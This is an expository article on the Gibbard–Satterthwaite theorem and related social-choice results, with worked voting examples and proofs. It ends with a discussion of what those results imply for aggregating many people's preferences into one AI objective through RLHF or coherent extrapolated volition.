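# The Gibbard–Satterthwaite Theorem and the Aggregation of Human Preferences into an AI Objective

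## What the theorem says

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is a result in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions based on their members' preferences. It concerns voting rules that pick a single winner from ranked ballots without using chance. If at least three options can win under such a rule, then either one fixed voter always gets her favourite, or a voter can sometimes do better by misstating her preferences. The philosopher Allan Gibbard published a proof in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite published a different one in 1975. Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want, cite the theorem when they ask whether anyone could combine many people's preferences into one objective for an AI. They usually cite it alongside Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem, which is about a different problem.

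### Rankings, rules and misreports

A ranking is an order of the options from best to worst. With three options, A, B and C, there are six rankings without ties, and BCA means B first, C second and A last. A ranking doesn't show how strongly a voter prefers one option to another. A voter who barely prefers B to C and a voter who would give up a year's pay to get B can both submit BCA.

A preference profile is the list of every voter's ranking of the options. A voting rule is a function that takes a preference profile and returns one winning option. The same ballots therefore always produce the same winner, and any rule that could end in a tie must include a tie-break.

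A voter manipulates a voting rule when she gets an outcome she truly prefers by reporting a preference she does not hold. Let $f$ be the voting rule and let $R_1, \dots, R_n$ be the true rankings of the $n$ voters. Voter $i$ can manipulate $f$ at this profile if there is some false ranking $R_i'$ such that, according to her true ranking $R_i$, the winner $f(R_1, \dots, R_i', \dots, R_n)$ is better than $f(R_1, \dots, R_i, \dots, R_n)$. "Manipulation" is purely a technical term here, as it is in Conitzer and Walsh's handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, where they grant that strategic voting may not be "manipulative" in the everyday sense.

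A rule is strategyproof if no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. This is a demanding property, because a single profitable lie by any voter, at any profile, is enough to violate it.

A dictatorship is a rule under which one fixed voter's favourite always wins, even when everyone else ranks it last. Being on the winning side in one election does not make a voter a dictator. Dictatorships are trivially strategyproof because the dictator gets her favourite by naming it and nobody else's ballot affects the result, so no voter can gain by lying.

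### Twenty-three voters

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) uses a profile of 23 voters and three options to show how much the choice of voting rule can matter.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

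The Borda count gives each option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot, so with three options a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. C has six first places and thirteen second places, so it wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.

Consider one of the nine voters who rank BCA. Her favourite, B, has lost to C by one point. If she reports BAC instead, B still gets two points from her, but C loses the point she gave it and drops to 24, level with B. If ties go to the option earlier in the alphabet, B wins. She gets her first choice instead of her second by lying about how she ranks A and C.

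Plurality, a simpler rule that counts only first places, can also be manipulated. B wins with 9 votes to A's 8 and C's 6, so the four CAB voters get their last choice. If one of them votes for A instead of C, A and B tie at 9 and A wins the alphabetical tie-break, an outcome she prefers.

This one profile therefore proves that both rules are manipulable. One could keep patching them or trying others, but by the theorem, any rule that cannot be manipulated is either a dictatorship or lets at most two options win.

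### The statement and its conditions

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, summarized the result he and Satterthwaite had proved: any scheme that selects a single option from ranked ballots without using chance is manipulable, dictatorial, or restricted to at most two possible outcomes.

The theorem applies only to deterministic rules that select exactly one winner. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice gives nobody a reason to lie, but the theorem does not cover lotteries, which are treated in its extensions. A rule that can return both A and B as acceptable also falls outside the theorem, though adding a fixed tie-break brings it back in.

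Voters may hold any ranking of the options, and the rule must pick a winner for every combination of rankings. Without this condition, the theorem's conclusion can fail. If the options lie on a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her ideal point, some strategyproof rules have no dictator.

Finally, at least three options must be able to win. With only two, majority voting is strategyproof, because a voter who switches her ballot can only help the option she likes less. An option counts toward the three only if it wins under some profile. Conitzer and Walsh state the theorem with the stricter requirement that every option on the ballot wins under some profile. Gibbard's version also covers a ballot of ten options, seven of which could never win. Gibbard added that the result holds whether or not voters may express indifference between options.

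The theorem does not require the rule to treat voters equally, treat options equally, or elect an option that everyone ranks first. A rule that counted one voter's ballot five times would also be manipulable, as long as at least three options could win and the other voters could sometimes outvote her.

### Some voter, in some profile

A voting rule is manipulable if, in at least one profile, at least one voter can get an outcome they prefer by lying about their preferences. With 23 voters and three options, there are $6^{23}$ profiles without ties, about 790 quadrillion, and a rule is manipulable even if this is possible in only one of them. So "every reasonable voting rule is manipulable" is a much weaker claim than "people will cheat in every vote".

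Instant runoff voting, for example, eliminates the option with the fewest first places, transfers those ballots to their next choice, and repeats. In the profile above, C is eliminated first and A then beats B by 12 to 11. No voter can get a better result by changing only their own ballot, not even the nine BCA voters, who get their last choice. If one of those nine instead truly held the ranking CBA, A would still win by 12 to 11 with honest ballots. But one of the remaining BCA voters could then put C first, leaving B with the fewest first places. B would be eliminated and C would beat A by 15 to 8, giving that voter her second choice instead of her last. A rule is manipulable in the theorem's sense if at least one such profile exists.

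Finding a lie that helps is a separate difficulty. The voter must know a good deal about how the others will vote and be able to work out her best reply, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that neither is generally the case. A wrong guess can also leave her worse off. In the Borda example, one BCA voter who reports BAC gets B elected. If four of the nine do the same, C falls to 21 and A rises to 24, tying with B, and the alphabetical tie-break elects A, which all four like least. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of slides on the 1973 paper, notes that manipulability does not mean people are always able to manipulate, only that nothing guarantees they are not.

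Whether manipulation does any harm is disputed. The political theorists Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, see nothing wrong with voting for a compromise that one prefers to the likely winner. Some supporters of Ralph Nader did this in the 2000 US presidential election when they voted for Al Gore to keep George W. Bush out. So did the CAB voter who named A under plurality. The BCA voter under Borda looks worse by this standard, because she promoted an option she dislikes only to defeat another.

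Conitzer and Walsh are more concerned about strategic voting. If voters desert an option because they expect it to lose, it may lose even though most of them like it, and the vote count won't show how popular it was. Voters who know less about the state of the race cast less effective ballots, and everyone puts effort into tactics that they could have used elsewhere. These problems seem serious in some settings and trivial in others. The theorem doesn't help distinguish these settings, because it doesn't measure how often manipulation occurs or how much it changes the outcome.

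### From a guess in 1961 to two proofs

The philosopher Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson, a young voting theorist, published the conjecture in *Econometrica* in 1961, twelve years before anyone proved it. Their paper was mainly about something else and mentioned the conjecture in passing, as Salles recalls in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*. They wrote that "it seems unlikely that there is any voting procedure" in which voters could never gain by voting strategically.

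Dummett did not try to prove the theorem before others did. In *An Interview with Michael Dummett*, a 2004 conversation published by Fara and Salles, he said he had assumed a proof would be "frightfully difficult". He learned that others had found one only when he was preparing a book on voting and read a history of the field that Amartya Sen had lent him. He then worked out his own proof and was extremely annoyed to realise he could have done so at any time.

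In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved the conjecture for voting systems without chance by deriving it from a broader theorem about games in which the players' moves need not be ballots. Satterthwaite, who finished his doctorate the same year, reached the result independently and by a quite different route. The title of his 1975 paper, "Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions" (see the slides in Eichinger 2009, *Mark Allen Satterthwaite*), refers to Arrow's older theorem.

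### Arrow's theorem

Arrow also started from a preference profile, but he wanted more out of it than a winner. He asked for a collective ranking of all the options, one that a society could treat as its own order of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions on any method of producing one:

- Unrestricted domain: the method works for every possible profile.
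- Social ordering: the result is always a genuine ranking, perhaps with ties, and never goes round in a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of any two options depends only on how voters order those two, and not on where they place anything else.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose every strict preference the collective ranking must share.

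With three or more options, no method satisfies all five.

Pairwise majority voting compares the options two at a time and follows the majority each time. Among the 23 voters, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These results form a cycle, so they give no ranking, and the rule violates social ordering. The Borda count always yields a ranking, but it violates independence, as the earlier lie proves. When the BCA voter reported BAC, moving A above C, C lost its one-point lead over B and the two tied, even though no voter's order of B and C had changed.

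Arrow said, in remarks reprinted in a Macmillan textbook, that he had shown "the contradictions are possible, not that they are necessary". For any procedure, some set of preferences leads to trouble. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem has the same logical form and can be misread in the same way, as a claim that every set of preferences leads to trouble.

The two theorems differ in other respects. Arrow took the reported rankings as given, without reference to any true rankings behind them, and asked whether an acceptable collective ranking follows. His theorem would therefore hold even if voters never lied. Gibbard and Satterthwaite dropped the collective ranking, and with it the conditions about unanimity and independence. *Lecture 2* (Demuynck, 2026) gives the natural reason for this, that a group often needs only the best option and not a complete order of the rest. Gibbard and Satterthwaite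 replaced Arrow's conditions with a single requirement about incentives, that no voter can ever get an outcome she prefers by misreporting her ranking. Their dictator need only get her favourite option, whereas Arrow's gets her way on every pair of options about which she has a strict preference.

The usual response to Arrow is to give up independence, which Conitzer and colleagues describe as the general lesson of the literature that followed him. If the collective order of A and B can depend partly on other options, many workable methods become available, including the Borda count. But the BCA voter exploited exactly this dependence on a third option. Vlek recounts that as early as 1960 the economist William Vickrey observed that independence, together with a condition that extra support never hurts an option, rules out manipulation. He also conjectured the converse, which Gibbard's proof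 confirmed.

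## Why the theorem holds, and when it does not

The proof starts from a strategyproof rule and finds a voter who controls it. Ballots are rankings without ties, and there are at least three options, each of which wins under some profile. (If some options never win, one can strike them off the ballots and run the argument on the rest.)

### From strategyproofness to a dictator

A rule is monotone if the winner still wins after ballots change, provided that no voter who ranked the winner above another option now ranks it below that option. The Borda count isn't monotone. When one of the 23 voters changes their ballot from BAC to BCA, C wins instead of B, even though B is still first on that ballot.

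Every strategyproof rule is monotone. Endriss (2023) proves this in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* by changing ballots one at a time. Suppose X wins, and each voter then submits a new ballot that still ranks X above every alternative it was above before. If X no longer wins at the end, some voter's new ballot was the first to change the winner, from X to some Y. There are two cases.

- Her new ballot ranks X above Y. If that ballot is her true ranking, she gains by submitting the old one, which elects X.
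- Her new ballot ranks Y above X. Then her old ballot did too, since X lost no ground to Y. If the old ballot is her true ranking, she gains by submitting the new one, which elects Y.

Either way some voter can profit from a lie, so the rule was not strategyproof.

A monotone rule under which every option can win must elect any option that everyone ranks first. Suppose everyone ranks A first. Because every option can win, A wins under some other profile. Changing that profile to this one moves no option above A on any ballot, since A ends up first on all of them, so by monotonicity A still wins.

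The remaining step is to show that these two properties imply a dictator, a result that Eitan Muller and Satterthwaite published in 1977. The lecture slides *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Mehlhorn, Cembrano and Shahkarami, 2025) follow a proof by the economist Philip Reny. When one voter swaps two neighbouring options on her ballot under a monotone rule, the winner can change only from the option that fell to the option that rose. If the original winner is not the option that fell, it has lost no ground and still wins. If the winner does change, the new one must be the option that rose, because any other option would lose no ground when she swapped back and so would have been winning already.

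The argument runs through five profiles. Options that the table leaves out can stand in any order.

| Profile | Voters before the pivot | The pivot | Voters after the pivot | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B first, A second | A first, B second | A first, B last | A |
| 2 | B first, A second | B first, A second | A first, B last | B |
| 3 | B first, A last | A first, B second | A next to last, B last | A |
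| 4 | C, B, A in the last three places | A, C, B in the first three places | C, A, B in the last three places | A |
| 5 | C, B, A in the last three places | A, C, B in the first three places | C, B, A in the last three places | A |

We start with every voter ranking A first and B last, so A wins. We then raise B one place at a time to the top of the first voter's ballot, then the second voter's, and so on. B must win once it is first on every ballot, so the winner changes at some point, and this can happen only when B passes A on some voter's ballot. We call that voter the pivot. Profiles 1 and 2 are the ones just before and just after B passes A on her ballot.

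We get profile 3 from profile 2 in two steps. First, every voter except the pivot moves A down, to last place if they come before the pivot and to just above B if they come after her. No option has moved above B on any ballot, so B still wins. Then the pivot puts A back above B, and the winner is either A or B. B is above and below exactly the same options on every ballot as in profile 1, so if B won in profile 3, it would also have won in profile 1. B did not win in profile 1, so A wins in profile 3.

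Profile 4 introduces a third option, C, and this is the step where the proof needs three options. No voter has moved another option above A since profile 3, so A still wins. In profile 5 the voters after the pivot swap A and B, so the winner either stays A or becomes B. But every voter now ranks C above B, so if B won, it would still win after they all moved C to the top of their ballots. That is impossible, because C must win when everyone ranks it first. So A wins in profile 5, where the pivot ranks it first and everyone else ranks it last.

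Changes to the other ballots cannot lower A any further, so by monotonicity A wins whenever the pivot ranks it first, however the others vote. By the same argument, every other option has a voter who can impose it. This must be the same voter each time, the dictator, since otherwise two voters could impose different winners at once.

*Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) shows that almost the same argument proves Arrow's theorem. The Arrow version replaces "wins" with "comes top of the collective ranking", unanimity with weak Pareto, and monotonicity with independence, and a nearly identical series of profiles then leads to Arrow's dictator. *Social Choice Theory in HOL* (Nipkow, 2009) checks proofs of Arrow's theorem by computer and derives the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem as a corollary. *Weak pairwise justifiability as a common root* (Barberà, Moreno and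 Nicolò) derives both theorems from one principle.

### Scores and utilities

Gibbard's general theorem of 1973 applies to any procedure without chance, including those that ask voters for scores or utilities. These can show how much voters care, which rankings leave out. The theorem concerns game forms, in which each person chooses an action and the combination of actions fixes the outcome. An action can be a ranking, a list of scores out of 100, or a complete plan for a negotiation lasting many rounds. An action is dominant for someone if it serves her at least as well as any other action would, whatever the others do. If at least three outcomes are possible and nobody is a dictator, then at least one person has no dominant action for some preferences she could have.

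This is closely related to the result about ballots. Suppose everyone always had a dominant action. One could then build a voting rule that takes people's rankings, finds each person's dominant action, and plays it for them. In Vlek's notation, $v(P_1, \dots, P_n) = g(\sigma_1(P_1), \dots, \sigma_n(P_n))$, where $g$ is the game form and $\sigma_k$ turns person $k$'s ranking into an action. Nobody could gain by lying to this rule, so with three possible outcomes it would have a dictator, and so would the game form.

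Approval voting is a simple test case. Each voter approves as many options as she likes, and the option with the most approvals wins. In an example with three voters, ties are broken alphabetically and one voter prefers A to B and B to C.

- If the others approve {A, B} and {B}, she should approve only A. That ties A with B at two approvals each and elects A, whereas approving B as well elects B.
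- If the others approve {B, C} and {C}, she should approve B, which ties it with C and elects it. Approving only A elects C.

Neither ballot misstates her ranking, but which one serves her better depends on how the others vote, and a finer scoring scale doesn't remove that dependence.

### Chance

Voting rules that use chance require a different definition of strategyproofness, because voters compare lotteries. Conitzer and Walsh give the example of a voter who prefers A to B to C and must choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. If her utilities for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0, she chooses B, because the lottery's expected utility is only 1.5. If her utility for B is 1 instead, she chooses the lottery. A rule that uses chance is strategyproof if honest reporting maximizes a voter's expected utility for every set of utilities that fits her ranking.

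In his 1977 paper Gibbard described every such rule for ranked ballots. Each one is a lottery over simpler rules, and under each of the simpler rules either only one voter's ballot has any effect or only two options can ever win. He gave three examples, which he called unattractive:

- draw a ballot from a hat and elect its first choice;
- draw two options from a hat and hold a majority vote between them;
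- toss a coin to decide which of these two methods to use.

If the rule must also give no chance to an option that every voter ranks below the same alternative, then with three or more options it must be a random dictatorship. Such a rule draws one voter by lot, perhaps with unequal odds, and picks her favourite. Under the stricter efficiency condition that no other lottery may ever be better for everyone in expected utility, the rule must be an ordinary dictatorship.

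Gibbard's *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978) extended the result from ranked ballots to any procedure in which each person has finitely many actions. Aanund Hylland then considered rules that may make full use of the utilities voters report. He proved in an unpublished 1980 paper that random dictatorship is still the only strategyproof rule that elects an option whenever everyone likes it best, so such a rule cannot use what voters report about how strongly they feel.

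Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, give a simpler proof of Hylland's theorem and an example of a flaw in random dictatorship. A thousand voters choose among 1,001 options. Each has a different favourite, and all of them rank the remaining option second. That option looks like the obvious compromise, but random dictatorship never picks it. They also found a small gap in the theorem. Other strategyproof rules exist if unequal utilities must differ by at least some minimum amount. As that minimum shrinks towards zero, these rules approach random dictatorship wherever they converge.

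### Several winners

A rule might also return a set of winners without choosing among them. Whether a voter can gain by lying then depends on how she compares sets. Endriss uses two types of voter: an optimist judges a set by the member she likes best, and a pessimist by the member she likes least. Duggan and Schwartz proved in 2000 that returning a set offers only a limited way around the theorem. If there are at least three options, each can be the sole winner, and neither optimists nor pessimists can ever gain by lying, then there is a voter whose favourite is always among the winners.

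This conclusion is weaker than dictatorship, and it allows at least one rule that treats voters equally, which is to return every option that somebody ranks first. An optimist already has her favourite in the set, and a pessimist can't remove anyone else's. With a large and varied electorate, though, the set may contain nearly every option, and somebody still has to choose from it. The original theorem applies again if a fixed tie-break settles the choice, and Conitzer and Walsh point out that Gibbard's results on lotteries apply if the choice is random. They report more encouraging results under other assumptions about how voters compare sets, but those results hold only if the voters don't know how the final choice will be made.

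### Two options, a line, and money

Each real exception violates one of the theorem's premises. Majority voting between two options violates the premise that at least three options can win. Splitting a larger choice into a series of two-way votes doesn't avoid the theorem, because the series as a whole still has at least three possible outcomes. If the 23 voters choose between A and B and the winner then faces C, honest votes elect C. But a single ABC voter can make B win by voting for B in the first round.

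The theorem assumes that voters may hold any ranking of the options. This assumption fails when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie on a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her ideal point. Under the median rule, each voter reports her ideal point and the middle one wins. If five people who share an office want it at 17, 19, 20, 22 and 25 degrees, the median is 20.

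The person who wants 25 would like the room warmer. If she reports 35, hers is still the highest of the five numbers and the median is still 20. She can move the median only by reporting a number below 20, which makes the room colder. If she reports 18, for example, the median falls to 19. The same reasoning applies in reverse to those who want it cooler, and the person who wants 20 already has what she wants. If the rule took the average instead, the person who wants 25 could gain by exaggerating. The average of the honest reports is 20.6, and she could raise it to 23.6 by reporting 40.

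The median also beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. But the rule is strategy-proof only if preferences are single-peaked. Suppose the fifth person's favourite is 25 but, failing that, she would rather have it cold enough for a jumper, so she prefers 19 to 20. She then gains by reporting 18. Rejecting ballots that aren't single-peaked would not solve this because, as Conitzer and Walsh observe, it just forces such voters to lie. The exception also doesn't extend easily to options that vary along two or more dimensions. Dutta and colleagues cite a result that random dictatorship returns in that case, even if every voter has a single ideal point and well-behaved preferences around it.

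Money payments also restrict preferences. An outcome now includes both the chosen option and what each person pays, and everyone prefers to pay less, so most rankings of outcomes can't occur. The standard method is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme, named after Vickrey and the economists Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Each person states what every option is worth to her in money, and the option with the highest total wins. Each person then pays the loss her presence causes the others, which is the highest total value they could have had without her minus their total value under the winning option.

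| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| Eli | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Fay | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 65 |

C wins. Without Dee, the other two would have chosen B, which is worth 50 to them. C is worth 45 to them, so Dee pays the difference of 5. C is worth 20 to her, so she comes out 15 ahead. If she instead claimed that A was worth 70 to her, A would win, but she would pay 50, the full amount the others lost, and have no net gain.

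The general reason is visible in her net gain. If $x$ is the winner and $v_j$ is person $j$'s valuation, person $i$ ends up with

$$v_i(x) + \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x) - \max_y \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(y).$$

The last term doesn't depend on her report. The first two add up to everyone's total value, including her true value, and if she reports honestly, the scheme chooses the option that maximizes this total. So she can't do better than by reporting honestly.

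Using payments does escape the theorem, but it assumes that people value money in the same way whatever their wealth, and it gives more weight to those who can pay more. The payments also can't simply go back to the people who made them, because a refund that depended on the reports could change the incentives again.

### Hard to find, or rare

Two other defences rest on the claim that manipulation is possible but won't matter much. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed in 1989 that a rule may be safe in practice if a beneficial lie is too hard to compute. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), a study of leaderboards, still starts from the fact that the theorem does not determine how difficult manipulation is.

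In the basic problem, a voter knows everyone else's ballot and must work out whether she can make a particular option win. This is easy for many rules. Under the Borda count, she puts that option first, then fills each lower place with any option that can go there without overtaking it. If no remaining option fits, no ballot can make her option win. But for instant runoff voting, Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that the problem is NP-hard. Unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong, every method of solving it becomes impractically slow on some elections as the number of options grows. The problem is also NP-hard under Borda when two voters try to coordinate their lies.

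Computational hardness is weak protection against manipulation. With three options, a voter has only six possible ballots and can try them all, although under some rules manipulation is still hard for a coalition whose votes have unequal weights. NP-hardness also describes only the worst cases, which may be rare. Conitzer and Walsh report that in experiments an algorithm often found manipulations of instant runoff quickly, even with hundreds of options.

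The other defence is that profiles open to manipulation may be very rare. Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan (2008), in *Elections can be manipulated often*, gave the first general answer, for three options and rules that treat the options alike. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, dropped the condition of equal treatment. They assume that each voter's ranking is random, with all rankings equally likely. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest share of profiles whose result would have to change to make the rule a dictatorship or leave it only two possible winners. If one of the $n$ voters, chosen at random, swaps her ballot for a random one, she gains with probability at least $C\varepsilon^6/n$, or $C'\varepsilon^2/n$ if the rule treats options alike. They describe the constant $C$ as "extremely low".

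Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, covered any number of options $k$ from three up, again without requiring equal treatment. This matters because even an alphabetical tie-break treats options unequally. If one would have to change a rule's winner in at least a share $\varepsilon$ of profiles to make it strategyproof, then the share of profiles where someone can manipulate is at least

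$$\frac{\varepsilon^{15}}{10^{39}\, n^{67}\, k^{166}}.$$

This lower bound on the share of manipulable profiles is very small. With 23 voters, three options and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is less than $10^{-224}$, while the original theorem already guarantees one profile in $6^{23}$, or about $10^{-18}$. With three options and the same $\varepsilon$, the new bound exceeds the old one only from around 400 voters. Mossel and Rácz did not try to optimize their bounds and say they are not tight. They proved that when votes are random, no reasonable rule makes the share of manipulable profiles shrink exponentially as voters and options are added.

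Manipulation could still be rare. Friedgut and colleagues note that under plurality with $n$ voters, a single voter can manipulate in only $1/\sqrt{n}$ of random profiles, up to a constant factor. For a million voters, that is on the order of one in a thousand. Real votes aren't random, and no such theorem could hold for every pattern of voting, since an electorate might always produce profiles in which nobody can gain. It may also be that only a few voters can ever manipulate. The defence that manipulation is rare therefore depends on how a particular electorate votes.

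*How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) measures how much a lie can achieve, rather than how often one works, by comparing it with casting extra honest copies of one's own ballot. Under any rule that treats voters equally and lets each of $m$ options win, there are cases where one lie helps a voter more than $k$ extra honest votes, for some $k$ of at least $m-3$. With ten options, that is at least seven votes. The Borda count meets this bound exactly, so no such rule does better than Borda by this worst-case measure.

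## The argument against one AI objective for many people

Suppose an AI has to act for many people who disagree about what it should do. An obvious plan is to combine their preferences into one objective and build the AI to pursue it. Critics of this plan reply that social choice theory has already ruled out every acceptable way of combining them. That reply can rest on any of three claims:

- No method of ranking outcomes collectively satisfies all of Arrow's conditions.
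- If a rule chooses among three or more outcomes without chance and without a dictator, someone can sometimes gain by misreporting. This is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.
- No method can guarantee individual rights to at least two people and also respect every unanimous preference. The economist Amartya Sen proved this in 1970.

Arrow's and Sen's theorems take people's preferences as given, so they would apply even if everyone were honest. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem matters only if people can affect the result by what they report or do.

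Different writers use different theorems. In the LessWrong post *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, lukeprog (2011) raised Arrow's theorem as a problem for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applied Arrow's and Sen's theorems to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs. Conitzer and colleagues cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to support a more modest conclusion, that developers can't always take feedback at face value.

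### Mishra's impossibility claim

Mishra supposes that the people who compare outputs are representative of the wider population, and asks which voting rule should combine their judgments. He concludes that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". His argument doesn't use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem or depend on anyone lying.

Arrow's theorem does bear on RLHF, because training produces a reward model whose scores amount to a collective ranking of outputs. This ranking must violate at least one of Arrow's conditions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that if there are unlimited comparisons and the model can give each output any score, standard training ranks outputs exactly as the Borda count would. Of Arrow's conditions, the Borda count violates only independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Conitzer and colleagues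 also propose to relax.

When a voting rule gives up independence, adding an option can change which of the existing options wins. In the earlier example with 23 voters, C won the Borda count with 25 points to B's 24. Suppose we add a near-copy of B that every voter ranks just below B. B gains a point on every ballot, while C gains only 10 points, from the voters who rank it above B, so B now wins by 47 to 35. This could matter a good deal in practice, because language models readily produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though someone still has to decide which answers count as close.

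They also report a worse failure. In real training, the scores of different outputs depend on shared parameters, so the reward model can score one output above another that every labeler prefers. This failure comes from the restricted form of the reward model, not from Arrow's theorem.

Arrow's theorem implies that developers have to choose which of its conditions to give up. Two developers could train on the same comparisons and get models that rank outputs differently. That seems a good reason for developers to publish their voting rules, as Mishra proposes, but it doesn't make alignment impossible.

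His other premise is Sen's theorem. Sen held that if you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most people would prefer white. When two options differ only in something private to one person, she has a right over that pair if society never chooses the one she likes less when the other is available. Sen proved that if people may hold any preferences, no method can give each of two people such a right and also reject every option that everyone ranks below some alternative.

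Mishra illustrates this with three things a model could output about a political party:

1. The party is fascist.
2. The party is not fascist.
3. The party's agenda is complicated and fits neither description.

Reinforcer A ranks three options in the order 3, 1, 2, and reinforcer B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that B's preference should decide between 1 and 3 and between 2 and 3. These decisions put 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, which gives the consistent order 2, 3, 1, although Mishra calls the result inconsistent. That order also respects the only preference A and B share, for 3 over 1. The example gives both rights to decide to B, whereas Sen's theorem requires two people with such rights.

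The example works if B instead ranks the outputs 1, 2, 3, perhaps because she dislikes evasive answers most. If A has the right to decide between 1 and 3, and B between 2 and 3, then A's choice rules out 1 and B's rules out 3. Both prefer 1 to 2, so unanimity rules out 2, and no output is left.

Even the repaired example supports much less than Mishra's conclusion that any AI built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Sen's theorem, like Arrow's, shows that its conditions conflict for some set of preferences, and Mishra's original example is a set for which they don't. A model's public statement about a party also doesn't seem private to A or to B. What the model tells A in her own conversation might be private to her, but the model can then give A and B different answers. In that case, rights and unanimity will conflict only if people also care about what the model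 tells others.

Neither theorem depends on anything specific to RLHF, so if Mishra's inference were sound, it would also show that democratic legislation is impossible. His alternative, building AI systems for narrower groups, helps only if the members of those groups disagree less, because both theorems already apply with two people and three outputs.

### Adding up utilities

In the debate about CEV, lukeprog imagined an AI that had extrapolated everyone's values and found that their preferences still conflicted. He proposed avoiding Arrow's theorem by using the strength of people's preferences, which rankings leave out. He claimed that neuroscience had found a natural unit for this strength, the rate at which neurons fire.

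*A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), an anonymous post on LessWrong, replied that this doesn't help. Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler had extended Arrow's theorem in 1977 to preferences with strengths, provided that small changes in preferences cause only small changes in the result. But the commenter Qiaochu Yuan pointed out that their theorem treats the scale of each person's utilities as meaningless, so it doesn't apply if one fixes the scales and adds up the utilities. Yuan thought that a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi was more relevant.

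*Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, another LessWrong post, sets out the argument. Suppose that every person and the AI maximize expected utility, and that the AI prefers one prospect to another whenever everybody does. Suppose also that there is at least one pair of prospects on which everybody has the same strict preference. Then the AI's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs,

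$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, U_i(x),$$

where $U_i$ is person $i$'s utility function and her weight $w_i$ is the same for every outcome $x$. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, add that everyone must also hold the same beliefs about how likely things are. They describe this theorem as the usual technical argument for aggregating preferences in AI alignment.

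An example from the comments under the Harsanyi post shows why other methods can fail. One person values options A, B and C at 0, 1 and 4, and another values them at 4, 1 and 0. The AI is equally likely to face a choice between A and B or a choice between B and C. If it protects whoever would be worse off, it picks B in both cases and each person gets 1. If it adds up their utilities, it picks A in the first case and C in the second, and each person's expected utility is 2.

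However, assuming that the AI maximizes expected utility limits which compromises it can strictly prefer. Another comment describes a party that wants the universe turned into paperclips and a rival that wants staples, each with a 30% chance of winning a fight. Neither would accept an AI certain to give the other everything, but both would do better with a fair coin toss than by fighting. An expected-utility maximizer can't strictly prefer the toss to both of its possible results. According to the same discussion, Yudkowsky suggested choosing the AI's utility function by coin toss, which in this case is a random dictatorship.

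The theorem also doesn't determine how much weight each person gets. If we multiply a person's utility function by 100, it still describes the same preferences, but it counts for 100 times as much in the sum. Wei Dai raised this objection to lukeprog, and thought it morally indefensible to adopt whatever scale a brain happens to use. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise argue that comparing utilities between people needs a moral justification, which utility theory can't supply.

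If someone settles the scales and weights anyway, adding up people's values avoids Arrow's theorem, which assumes that rankings are the only input. The totals always give an order of the options, and the order of any two depends only on how much people value those two.

It doesn't avoid Gibbard's general theorem of 1973, which covers reports of any kind. In the earlier example, Dee, Eli and Fay's valuations of A, B and C added up to 50, 50 and 65. Dee valued A at 50 and C at 20. If there are no payments and she claims that A is worth 70 to her, A beats C by 70 to 65 and she gains 30.

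One could rescale each person's reports to run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best. If everyone reports honestly, C still wins with 2.15, against 1.67 for B and 1 for A. But Eli, who values B at 40, C at 30 and A at 0, can claim that C is worth nothing to him. That lowers C's total to 1.4, so B wins.

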